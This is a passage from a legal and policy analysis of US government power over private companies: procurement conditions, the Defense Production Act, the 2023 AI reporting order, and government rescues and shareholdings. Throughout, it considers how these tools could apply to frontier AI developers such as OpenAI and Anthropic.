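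The government asked for a rehearing, citing a clause that made the procurement power "paramount" to other laws. In May the D.C. Circuit called the government's reading far-fetched, because it would let a president issue purchasing orders as if no other statute existed. The judges then explained why Kahn had come out differently.

| | Carter's order | Clinton's order |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest contract affected | Above $5 million | Above $100,000 |
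| Condition | Follow wage and price standards | Do not permanently replace lawful strikers |
| Companies affected | All large contractors, with or without unions | Contractors facing strikes |
| Claimed benefit to the government | Lower prices | Shorter strikes and experienced workers |
| Conflict with another statute | None, according to the court | National Labor Relations Act |

The difference depended on whether the government was acting as a regulator or as a customer. The Supreme Court had already made this distinction for the states. In 1986 it stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, because the state was punishing conduct unrelated to its purchases. In 1993 it let a Massachusetts agency require a union agreement on the cleanup of Boston Harbor, because the agency was trying to get one project finished. Silberman's panel thought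 Clinton was acting as a regulator, since he wanted to shift the balance of power between unions and employers generally.

The distinction from Kahn is less clear than the judges suggested. A 7 percent limit on wage increases gave employers a strong reason to refuse anything higher, so Carter's order also affected what unions could win. The full court declined to rehear the case, but a dissenting judge doubted that a D.C. Circuit panel should apply to the president a doctrine that courts had used against the states.

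### What a government customer can demand

In later cases the same court read Reich narrowly. In 2002 it upheld George W. Bush's order on union agreements in federally funded construction, reversing a trial judge who had relied on Reich. The D.C. Circuit (2003) also upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices about union dues. But it rejected the government's suggestion that judges should be more lenient because a company can do business elsewhere. Wright had relied on much the same idea in 1979.

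Other appeals courts have since disagreed about the Procurement Act itself. In 2022 several of them blocked Joe Biden's requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against Covid-19, mostly because it had too little to do with purchasing. Courts then split over his minimum wage for contractors' workers.

Suppose a president told agencies to buy AI models only from developers that allow the government every lawful use. If the condition applied only to the copies the government buys, it would probably survive under either case, because a customer may decide what product suits its needs. If the president also required developers to drop their restrictions for every other customer, he would look much more like a regulator.

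Even then, Reich would be of limited help to a developer. Clinton lost because his order conflicted with a particular statute, and no comparable federal law protects a developer's right to restrict the use of its models. The developer would have to argue that the condition had no close connection with economy or efficiency. That argument failed in 1979 but had more success in the vaccine cases.

A developer might have a stronger claim if the government punished it for its opinions. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended a trash hauler's contract after he criticized its officials. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects existing contractors from such retaliation, but the government can win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway. The Court did not decide whether companies bidding for their first contract have the same protection.

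Procedure also matters when the government stops doing any business with a company. In *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964), the appeals court in Washington agreed that nobody has a right to a federal contract, but held that officials could not blacklist a company without notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. An agency can therefore choose one AI developer's model over another's for a single contract with little explanation, but it needs evidence and a fair procedure to bar a developer from future contracts.

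## The Defense Production Act as a substitute for seizure

A company can normally decline a federal contract, but the Defense Production Act (DPA) sometimes lets the president make it accept a government order and fill that order before its other work. The act has not authorized the president to requisition property since 1953, but presidents still use it more than any other law to direct private production.

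### The three surviving titles

Title I contains the compulsory powers. A priority order, which officials call a rated order, moves a contract to the front of a company's queue. Allocation lets the president control how materials, services and facilities are distributed. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs without such control would cause appreciable hardship. He does not need those findings for a single priority order.

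Title III lets the government pay companies to expand. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the available tools as loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. In a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy future output, which makes building a plant less risky for the company. The president normally has to make a formal finding first, and an act of Congress is required if direct purchases and subsidies to fix one shortage total more than $50 million. The president can waive both rules in a national emergency or to prevent a severe shortage, and presidents regularly use this power.

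Title VII lets the government demand information from companies, with a fine of up to $10,000 or a prison term for those that refuse. The Commerce Department usually relies on this power when it studies defense suppliers. In November 2026, Commerce and the Defense Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing, which Newsroom America lists among its stories on the act. Title VII also lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. Shipping companies have such an agreement to provide vessels in a war.

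### One order from the agency to the supplier

If the Army orders interceptor missiles, Commerce Department regulations require the contract to include a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is compulsory. Most orders have the lower of two ratings, DO. The higher rating, DX, is for the few most urgent programs. Any rated order comes ahead of all unrated work, and a DX order comes ahead of a DO order.

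The missile maker has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. If it accepts, it must reschedule other work if needed to deliver on time. It must also put the same rating on its own orders for rocket motors and electronics, and those suppliers must pass the rating on to theirs. A chemical company several steps down the chain may therefore have to delay commercial orders so that it can supply the missile program.

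The regulations also require a company to reject a rated order that it cannot fill by the requested date, though it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also reject a new order that would interfere with earlier orders of the same or a higher rating. It may refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale or payment, and it may refuse to supply something it does not sell, or something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. It may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one.

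A willful violation of Title I carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a large company, so the government's stronger remedy is to ask a court for an injunction. If a company refuses an order, the government could take over its plant only if the order also met the narrower conditions of another law, such as the Selective Service Act.

These grounds for refusal would matter to an AI developer. Since Title I covers services as well as materials, the government could probably place a priority order for access to a model the developer already sells. It would be harder to order a version without the usual restrictions, because the developer could say it does not supply one. A model the developer uses only internally would fit the two-year exception almost exactly. But these protections come from regulations, which the Commerce Department can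 change. The act itself lets the president require acceptance of an order by "any person he finds to be capable" of performing it.

### What separates an order from a seizure

| | Seizure of a plant | Priority order |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The company keeps title, but the government takes possession | The company keeps both |
| Management | A government official, often working through the company's executives | The company's own managers |
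| Control over wages | The government may change them | None |
| Payment to the company | Compensation for the use of the plant and for losses the government causes | The contract price |
| Delay to other customers | The owner may claim compensation for lost trade | The customers bear it and generally cannot sue the company |
| Refusal by the owner | Officials or soldiers can take physical control | Fine, prison or a court order |

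The liability rule matters because a company that obeys a priority order often breaks a contract with another customer. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's guide for contractors, quotes the section that protects companies from damages resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned a jury award of about $24 million to the airline, which had sued because McDonnell Douglas delivered its jets late during the Vietnam War. The court held that the protection could apply even when officials had asked for priority informally, without a written order. The government could therefore get much of the act's benefit by pressing companies informally.

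The customer usually cannot recover its loss from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire 1918 output of plate, and a buyer lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, so it owed the buyer nothing. More recently, in December 2020, priority orders for Covid-19 vaccines filled a contract manufacturer's production lines, and another customer, Horizon Therapeutics, ran short of its drug for thyroid eye disease for several months.

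The supplier can also bear costs that appear years later. During the Vietnam War, chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under orders backed by the act. They later paid to settle lawsuits by veterans, and two of the companies sought reimbursement from the government. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against them because the act gives a company a defense against claims but does not require the government to cover its losses.

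The larger an order is, the harder it is to distinguish from a seizure. If the government ordered nearly all of an AI developer's computing capacity for six months, the managers would stay in charge and the company would receive its usual price, but it would have little capacity left for other customers or for training its next model. The developer could argue that the order was a taking of its property and required further compensation. The government would answer that it was paying the market price for a service the company had chosen to sell. Courts have rarely had to consider how much of a company's output the government can order.

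### From the Korean War to routine purchasing

During the Korean War, officials used allocation to plan much of the industrial economy. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in July 1951, federal agencies estimated every quarter how much steel, copper and aluminum their programs would need. Officials divided the expected supply into allotments for manufacturers, who could pass them on to their own suppliers. By restricting metal, officials could limit how many passenger cars Detroit built. Allocation gave them more influence over production than Truman got from seizing the steel mills, which he did only to keep steel production going.

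The government also used Title III to expand metal production, partly by promising to buy aluminum that companies could not sell elsewhere. Some of the surplus that Johnson threatened to sell in 1965 came from those contracts.

The general allocation of metals ended in 1953, but priority orders continued. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million priority-rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or almost a thousand a day, according to a congressional audit cited by Haynes Boone. Most go to defense contractors that want the business, so the figure is not evidence that the government often compels unwilling owners.

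A clearer case of compulsion came in January 2001, during California's energy crisis. Natural gas suppliers feared that the utility Pacific Gas and Electric could not pay its bills and threatened to stop selling to it. Clinton used the DPA and a natural gas law to make them continue, and George W. Bush extended the orders for about two weeks. The suppliers kept their pipelines and management but could not refuse a risky customer while the orders were in force. The utility filed for bankruptcy in April.

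### Ventilators and meat in 2020

On March 27, 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, President Donald Trump directed his health secretary to use the act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. GM had been working for about a week with Ventec, a small ventilator company, and announced the same day that it would build the machines at its plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Trump complained that GM had first promised 40,000 ventilators quickly but was now offering only 6,000 in late April and wanted "top dollar".

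The health department announced a contract on April 8 for GM to supply 30,000 ventilators for $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. The first 6,132 were due by June 1 and the rest by the end of August. GM and Ventec completed the order on time.

The order probably did little to increase production. GM had chosen the partner and the plant before Trump acted, and the contract's first deadline was about a month later than the one in the offer he had called too slow. A priority rating may have helped GM get scarce parts, and the threat may have shortened the argument over price. But GM was already willing to do the work, and nobody can tell how much longer it would have taken without the order. By the time GM finished, hospitals needed far fewer ventilators than officials had feared in March, and many of the machines went into the national stockpile.

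GM had never sold ventilators, so under the usual regulations it might have refused to supply them. Trump's directive relied on the broader power over any company capable of doing the work. If GM had gone to court, judges might have had to decide whether that power lets a president order a company into a new line of business. GM cooperated, so the question remains unanswered. The answer would matter to an AI developer if the government told it to build a new version of its model.

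On April 28, Trump used the act to keep meat plants open after many had closed or slowed because of outbreaks among workers. His executive order declared meat and poultry scarce and critical and told the agriculture secretary to take appropriate action to keep processors running under federal health guidance. The order did not itself require plants to stay open, though news reports often said it did. The secretary is not known to have issued a compulsory order to any plant.

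Most meat companies wanted to operate, and the order helped them resist state and local health officials who wanted to close plants. A House subcommittee reported in 2022 that lawyers at Tyson Foods, one of the largest, had drafted a proposed order about a week before Trump signed his. Pork processing recovered over the next six weeks, but better protection at the plants and the return of sick workers also contributed. The same subcommittee had counted at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths among workers at five large companies in the first year of the pandemic.

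When workers' families sued Tyson, the company argued that the cases belonged in federal court because it had been acting under federal direction. Two federal appeals courts disagreed. They found that the government had encouraged the company to keep operating but had not taken control of its work.

### The 2023 reporting duty for AI developers

President Joe Biden was the first to use the act to regulate AI developers directly. In an executive order of October 30, 2023, he used its Title VII power to demand information. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, very large AI models with potential military or other dangerous uses.

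A developer had to report its training plans, how it protected training from theft, and who owned and held the model's weights. It also had to report the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do something dangerous, such as help design a biological weapon. Until the department wrote its own definition, these requirements applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological data.

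The order also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Such a cluster would reach the main training threshold in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. No model known at the time had passed the threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

Critics argued that Congress had meant the act to help the government obtain supplies, and that Biden was using it to supervise a new technology. The act lets the president collect information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, and safety testing has no obvious connection with a purchase. Biden's supporters could point to the clause that allows studies of whether industry can support national defense, since a model that can help with cyberattacks or weapons is relevant to such a study. The supporters probably had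 the better case for a single survey, but the critics' case was stronger against a permanent duty to report.

No court decided the question. The Commerce Department sent its first requests in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting requirement had never let officials stop a company from training or selling a model. The act still lets presidents demand information, so another president could use that power without new legislation.

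### Munitions and energy in 2026

Trump used the act repeatedly in 2026. A war with Iran had reduced US stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). On June 11, he sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a memorandum finding that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The finding uses the words that the act requires before the president consults industry about voluntary agreements, so the memorandum's main purpose seems to have been to let munitions companies coordinate production without breaking antitrust law.

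For energy, Trump relied on Title III. In April he found that natural gas pipelines, processing plants and related facilities were essential to national defense, and he waived the usual limits on spending. In October the administration offered up to $150 million for petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) describes another formal finding Trump made later that month, that shortfalls in energy production put national defense at risk.

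The administration said the refinery money would lower fuel prices, but experts who spoke to CBS News for *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* were skeptical. Their doubts are reasonable, since $150 million is small compared with the billions a new refinery costs.

None of these energy measures forced a company to do anything. They were closer to the shareholdings and subsidies of ordinary industrial policy than to Truman's seizure, and the companies that received the money had good reason to welcome it. The act's compulsory powers drew more attention in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use them against the AI developer Anthropic.

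### The dispute over breadth

The act defines national defense to include military and energy production, aid to foreign militaries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that this "ever-expanding definition" has let presidents of both parties subsidize favored industries. Biden used Title III for clean energy, including heat pumps, and some members of Congress objected. Trump then used it for gas and oil. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest payment would help a pipeline carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

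Funding for the act has also grown. The Congressional Research Service calculates that Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for it since fiscal year 2020. The Defense Department requested $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone.

Defenders of a broad act answer that Congress cannot predict which shortage will matter. Few people in 2019 would have put ventilators on a list of defense supplies, and a president who had to ask for a new law in March 2020 would have lost weeks. Congress itself added most of the items in the definition, and it can tighten the act at each renewal. It has renewed provisions of the act at least 53 times since 1950.

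Grabow's criticism is strongest against Title III, because presidents regularly waive its limits and the companies that benefit have no reason to sue. But this is mainly a reason to change the law, since a judge could hardly rule that energy falls outside a definition that names it. The flexibility argument is strongest in a sudden emergency and much weaker for a pipeline that will take years to build. For a company that fears government control, the breadth of Title I matters more, because it determines what the government can order the company to do.

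### The 2026 tariff ruling

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Learning Resources v. Trump* affects how lawyers can read the DPA, although the case concerned a different emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. That act lets a president "regulate" importation during a declared emergency, and Trump had used it to impose tariffs on imports from most countries. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs.

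Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to regulate imports did not include a power to tax them at any rate and for any length of time. The act never mentions tariffs, and no president had used it to impose them in almost half a century. Three of the six justices in the majority, including Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to say so clearly when it gives the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. The other three thought the ordinary rules for reading a statute were enough.

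A president who used the DPA to take control of an AI company would face both lines of argument. His lawyers might say that the power to "allocate" facilities on conditions he chooses lets him direct a developer's data centers or force the developer to hand over its model weights. But like the tariffs, this would be a new and very large power based on a general word in an old statute. The expiry of the DPA's separate requisition power would also count against him.

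The tariff ruling is less of an obstacle to ordinary priority orders. The act expressly lets the president require companies to accept them, and presidents have used that power since 1950. The ruling was also based partly on Congress's constitutional power to tax, which a purchase order does not involve. An order to retrain a model or remove its safeguards is a less clear case, because the government would call it a purchase of a service and the company would call it an order to create a new product. After the tariff ruling, judges would be more likely to ask for a clearer statement from Congress, though some might still defer to the president during a war. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

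### The December 2026 deadline

Most of the act's powers are temporary, though its protection from lawsuits is permanent. The temporary powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored them that November. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, but companies must still carry out existing ones. The law firm Haynes Boone adds that agencies can arguably keep placing priority orders under framework contracts they signed earlier.

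The act's powers were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. Congress avoided another lapse with a stopgap spending law, which passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48 (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). Trump signed the law on September 2, and it moved the act's expiration date to December 11, 2026. The act was therefore still in force on December 5.

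A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, has stalled. It would extend the powers to September 2031 but allow priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Presidents keep dozens of national emergencies in force for years, so a determined president could probably find one to justify an order. The limit might cause more trouble for the hundreds of thousands of routine military orders each year that have nothing to do with an emergency.

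The bill would also end the spending waivers in Title III and remove the rule that larger purchases and subsidies need an act of Congress. It would stop the government from using the act to buy shares if the purchase left it with 15 percent or more of a company. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. A new subcommittee would study how technologies including AI affect national defense, but the bill would not create a separate power over AI developers.

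The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 to 0. The bill's record lists no action after the committee reported it on April 15 (U.S. House of Representatives, *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026), and no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. In June its sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio, tried to attach it to the annual defense policy bill. His amendment would have limited government control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension (House Rules Committee, 2026).

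The House instead adopted an amendment by French Hill, chairman of the Financial Services Committee. The House Republican Cloakroom's guide to the floor votes, *H.R. 8800*, describes the amendment only as reauthorizing the act. The House passed the defense bill on July 22, largely along party lines. *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* (Picon, 2026) reported that the bill faced difficulty in the Senate because Democrats objected to the Iran war.

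In early December, Senate leaders were trying to combine the defense bill with another stopgap spending measure. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on December 3 that the text might appear that weekend, but the two parties had not settled their dispute over war funding. If Congress misses the deadline, the government will not be able to place a first priority order with an AI developer until Congress renews the act, though existing orders will remain binding.

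## Government control by rescue and shareholding, 1984 to 2026

The Defense Production Act leaves a company's owners and managers in place. But after Youngstown, the government took control of some very large companies and replaced the people who ran them. It could do so from 1984 to 2009 because the companies needed money to survive and only the government would supply it. Since 2025, President Trump has also obtained shares in return for grants and permissions, mostly from companies that were not about to fail.

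### Four rescues

| Company | Legal basis | Government's stake | New leadership | Length of control | Cost or return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank | Federal deposit insurance law | About 80 percent | John Swearingen, a retired oil executive, and William Ogden, a former Chase Manhattan banker | 1984 to 1991 | Cost about $1.1 billion |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee mortgages | Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 | Preferred shares, and rights to buy 79.9 percent of the common stock | Herbert Allison and David Moffett, both from finance | From September 2008, and still in force in early 2026 | $191 billion paid in, about $301 billion paid back |
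| AIG, an insurer | Emergency lending power in the Federal Reserve Act | 79.9 percent at first | Edward Liddy, former head of Allstate | September 2008 to December 2012 | Gain of about $23 billion |
| General Motors | Financial rescue law of October 2008, then a bankruptcy sale | 60.8 percent | Fritz Henderson, then Ed Whitacre, former head of AT&T | July 2009 to December 2013, with a majority until November 2010 | Loss of about $10.5 billion on $49.5 billion |

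Continental Illinois had about $40 billion in assets and many bad oil loans. Large depositors, many of them foreign, began withdrawing their money in May 1984. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, guaranteed every creditor, took over $5.1 billion of bad loans and put in $1 billion of new capital. Shareholders approved the plan that September, although it left them with a fifth of the company. Losses on the loans later grew so large that the FDIC took that fifth as well.

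Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went into conservatorship, in which a federal agency controls a financial company under a statute while the company continues to exist. Congress had passed that statute only weeks earlier. It let the agency step in if a company's board agreed, and it protected directors who agreed in good faith from shareholder suits. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson recalled in his memoir *On the Brink* (2010) that he told President George W. Bush beforehand, "The first sound they'll hear is their heads hitting the floor." Officials told both boards that the government would act with or without their consent, and both boards consented.

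This was the most complete control of the four. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), shareholders challenged a 2012 agreement that sent nearly all of the two companies' profits to the Treasury. The Supreme Court held that the statute let the conservator act for the public's benefit even when that was not best for the companies.

The rescue of General Motors had the weakest legal basis. On December 11, 2008, a bill to lend money to carmakers failed in the Senate. Eight days later Bush lent them money anyway, from a fund that Congress had created to buy troubled assets from "financial institutions". In March 2009 President Barack Obama's officials made the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign, and that July the government took a majority stake in the new company that emerged from bankruptcy.

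An opponent could have compared the rescue to Truman's seizure, because Congress had just considered the matter and declined to act, but General Motors wanted the money. Some Indiana pension funds challenged the use of bailout money to rescue Chrysler. A federal appeals court ruled that they lacked standing, the right to bring that claim, because the source of the money had not caused their loss. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside because the case was moot.

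Even a large majority stake gave officials less control than they might have expected. In March 2009 the government owned almost 80 percent of AIG when it paid about $165 million in bonuses to the unit whose trades had nearly destroyed the company. Officials said the contracts were binding, and AIG's chief executive, Edward Liddy, argued he needed those employees to unwind the trades. Politicians could also influence a company informally. General Motors agreed to keep a Massachusetts parts warehouse open for 14 more months after the local congressman, Barney Frank, spoke to its chief executive.

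### The AIG shareholders' suit

On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion at an initial interest rate above 11 percent. The government wanted 79.9 percent of the company in return. AIG's directors had a few hours to decide and expected to file for bankruptcy if they refused, so they accepted. The chief executive, Robert Willumstad, left at Paulson's request.

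Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the company's former head, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for tens of billions of dollars. The law let the Federal Reserve make emergency loans against collateral and charge interest, but did not mention taking a borrower's shares. Starr argued that the government had therefore taken the shareholders' property illegally. The government replied that AIG's board had agreed to the deal and could have turned it down.

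In *Starr International v. United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims held, as Starr had argued, that the Federal Reserve could not demand shares in exchange for a loan, and that the board's consent did not excuse an agency for taking more than its statute allowed. But he awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would have had worthless stock rather than a fifth of a surviving company.

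In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the finding of illegality as well. It held that any claim over the new shares belonged to AIG itself, because the deal had harmed shareholders only by diluting their stakes in the company. AIG's board had voted in January 2013 not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, leaving undecided whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully demand the shares.

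A president who obtains control by agreement is much less likely than Truman was to be blocked by the courts, because the company would normally be the one to sue, and its directors have just signed the agreement. They may also need more money from the government or owe their seats to it.

Wheeler's reason for awarding nothing would not help the government against a healthy company. If a profitable AI developer gave up 5 percent of its shares only because officials threatened it, its owners would be worse off than without the demand, and a court could calculate their loss. But the owners would still have to persuade the directors to sue, or show that the directors were unfit to make that decision.

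### The golden share in U.S. Steel

In 2025 the government gained lasting influence over U.S. Steel, whose mills Truman had seized and whose prices Kennedy had fought. The company had earned $384 million in 2024 and was not failing. The government had leverage because Japan's Nippon Steel wanted to buy the company for $14.1 billion, and a section of the Defense Production Act lets the president block a foreign takeover that threatens national security. Joe Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. Trump allowed it that June on condition that the government received a golden share, a special share that lets its holder veto specified company decisions.

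U.S. Steel needs Trump's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, close factories, or transfer production or jobs abroad, according to a list of the terms in Fortune (2025). The company's charter gives these rights to Trump while he is president and afterward to the Treasury and Commerce departments, S&P Global reported. The government also chooses one director. The companies had described this director as independent, but Trump appointed a Commerce Department lawyer in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025).

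The share proved useful within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that operations would stop in November, though they would still be paid. Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called the chief executive, said he would not allow the shutdown and warned that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days.

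Lutnick got much the same result by telephone that Truman had wanted in 1952, and the government owed no compensation because the company had agreed to the veto in advance. The veto lets a president stop U.S. Steel from closing a mill, but not order the company to build one or make a particular kind of steel.

### Intel and the minority stakes

The Intel deal was much larger, but it gave the government fewer formal rights. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past business ties to China. Tan visited the White House a few days later and kept his job. On August 22, Intel agreed to give the government up to 433.3 million shares, or about 10 percent of its stock.

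In return Intel received little new money. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its official notice to investors, puts the government's payments at $8.87 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion came from a grant Intel had already won under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and the rest came from a program to make chips for the military. Intel had lost almost $19 billion in 2024, so it benefited from getting the money sooner. It was also freed from many of the grant's conditions. The government dropped the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion it had paid earlier, as Fortune (2026) reported. In that respect, the government had less control over Intel after the deal.

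The government has no seat on Intel's board and must vote with the board on most matters. It may vote as it likes on anything that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government.

Two other terms are less passive. About 159 million of the shares are in escrow, and Commerce receives them as Intel collects the military money. If the program ends for any reason before Intel has collected all of it, Commerce gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the other half. The government also holds warrants that let it buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 percent within five years.

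By July 2026 Intel's share price had risen by nearly 400 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which implies a price of at least about $100. With shares at $100, selling the factories would let the government use its warrants to buy stock for about $19 billion less than it was worth, at the other shareholders' expense, so the warrants work almost like a veto over the sale.

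Other deals combine shares with purchases or options:

| Company | What the government obtained | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, a rare-earth miner | A 15 percent stake, which made the Defense Department the largest shareholder | A promise to buy all of its magnets for ten years, above a minimum price |
| Westinghouse, a nuclear company | A five-year option on 20 percent, and the power to force a stock market listing if the company is worth more than $30 billion | Help with financing and permits for $80 billion of reactors |
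| Trilogy Metals, a Canadian miner | A stake, and a ten-year option on another 3.75 percent at a cent a share | Investment in a mining project in Alaska |

Most of these terms come from *How the Government Invests*, a Council on Foreign Relations guide to the deals it tracks. The investment bank Jefferies describes the stakes as typically small, non-controlling and deliberately passive, with U.S. Steel as the exception.

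The federal government publishes no official list of its shareholdings. CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counted 29 deals worth $26.5 billion by mid-2026. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the government held shares in 40 companies by late October. The totals depend partly on what each source counts. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026), for example, includes pending deals and unused warrants but leaves out the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests mainly abroad.

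Cato leaves that agency out because Congress expressly allowed it to buy minority stakes. Fortune reported that no other agency with such holdings has clear authority to own shares. Intel warned investors that a court or Congress might later find all or part of its deal unauthorized. The CHIPS Act authorizes grants, loans and other kinds of agreement but does not mention shares, so the objection to the deal resembles the one that persuaded Wheeler in the AIG case. But it is hard to see who would raise it, because Intel agreed to the deal. Its shareholders have grown much richer since then, and they would face the same obstacle as Starr if they sued.

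*Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends such stakes as a way to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. It notes that foreign competitors have state funding and that private investors may follow the government's lead. It also warns that a government can't easily regulate an industry fairly while owning part of one company in it. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* proposes that every stake should have a defensible legal basis, a clear purpose and a planned exit, and that officials should first ask whether another tool would work better. The U.S. Steel share does poorly on the exit test because its rights pass to two departments when Trump leaves office. The four rescues did better on that test, apart from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

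### OpenAI's offer of a stake

By early December 2026, no frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable models) was publicly known to have given the government shares, though OpenAI had offered to. The company first approached the White House about a government stake more than a year before the idea became public in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

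On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them and appoint directors. Three days later, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The same day, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Sanders's plan as nationalization.

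In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed that the company give the government a 5 percent stake and that other developers do the same. OpenAI's stake would be worth $42.6 billion at its most recent valuation of $852 billion. Axios described the talks as very preliminary. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not agreed to take part, and a few days later PYMNTS reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). In November, Wu was still comparing ways the government could acquire such stakes (*Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, 2026).

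A 5 percent stake with Intel's voting terms would give the government a share of OpenAI's profits but almost no say in its decisions. Under Sanders's plan, the government would have half the votes and seats on the board, so it could choose the managers. This would amount to nationalization, but with the authority of Congress. The companies would probably argue that it was a taking of property, while the government would defend it as a tax.

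Altman presents the offer as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked more like an attempt to win the administration's favor. The government had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model only days earlier, which supports the investor's view. But OpenAI had raised the idea long before that dispute, so the delay cannot be the whole explanation.

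### What AI companies need from the government

Companies in financial distress consented easily in 2008 because refusing would have been worse for almost everyone who had a vote. AIG's directors had to choose between a government loan on harsh terms and bankruptcy, because no private lender would put up $85 billion overnight. General Motors had no other lender either. Managers who might have resisted, as Sewell Avery did at Montgomery Ward, had already lost their creditors' confidence.

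AI developers also need enormous sums. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and xAI lost $6.4 billion on $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic, by contrast, was heading for its first profitable quarter. Private investors were still eager to cover the losses at OpenAI and xAI, so the government was not the only source of money. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might backstop its borrowing, the reaction was so hostile that Altman said the company did not want guarantees for its data centers.

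This could change quickly if investors lost confidence. By late 2025, OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing, and a developer with such obligations and no new funding could end up in AIG's position.

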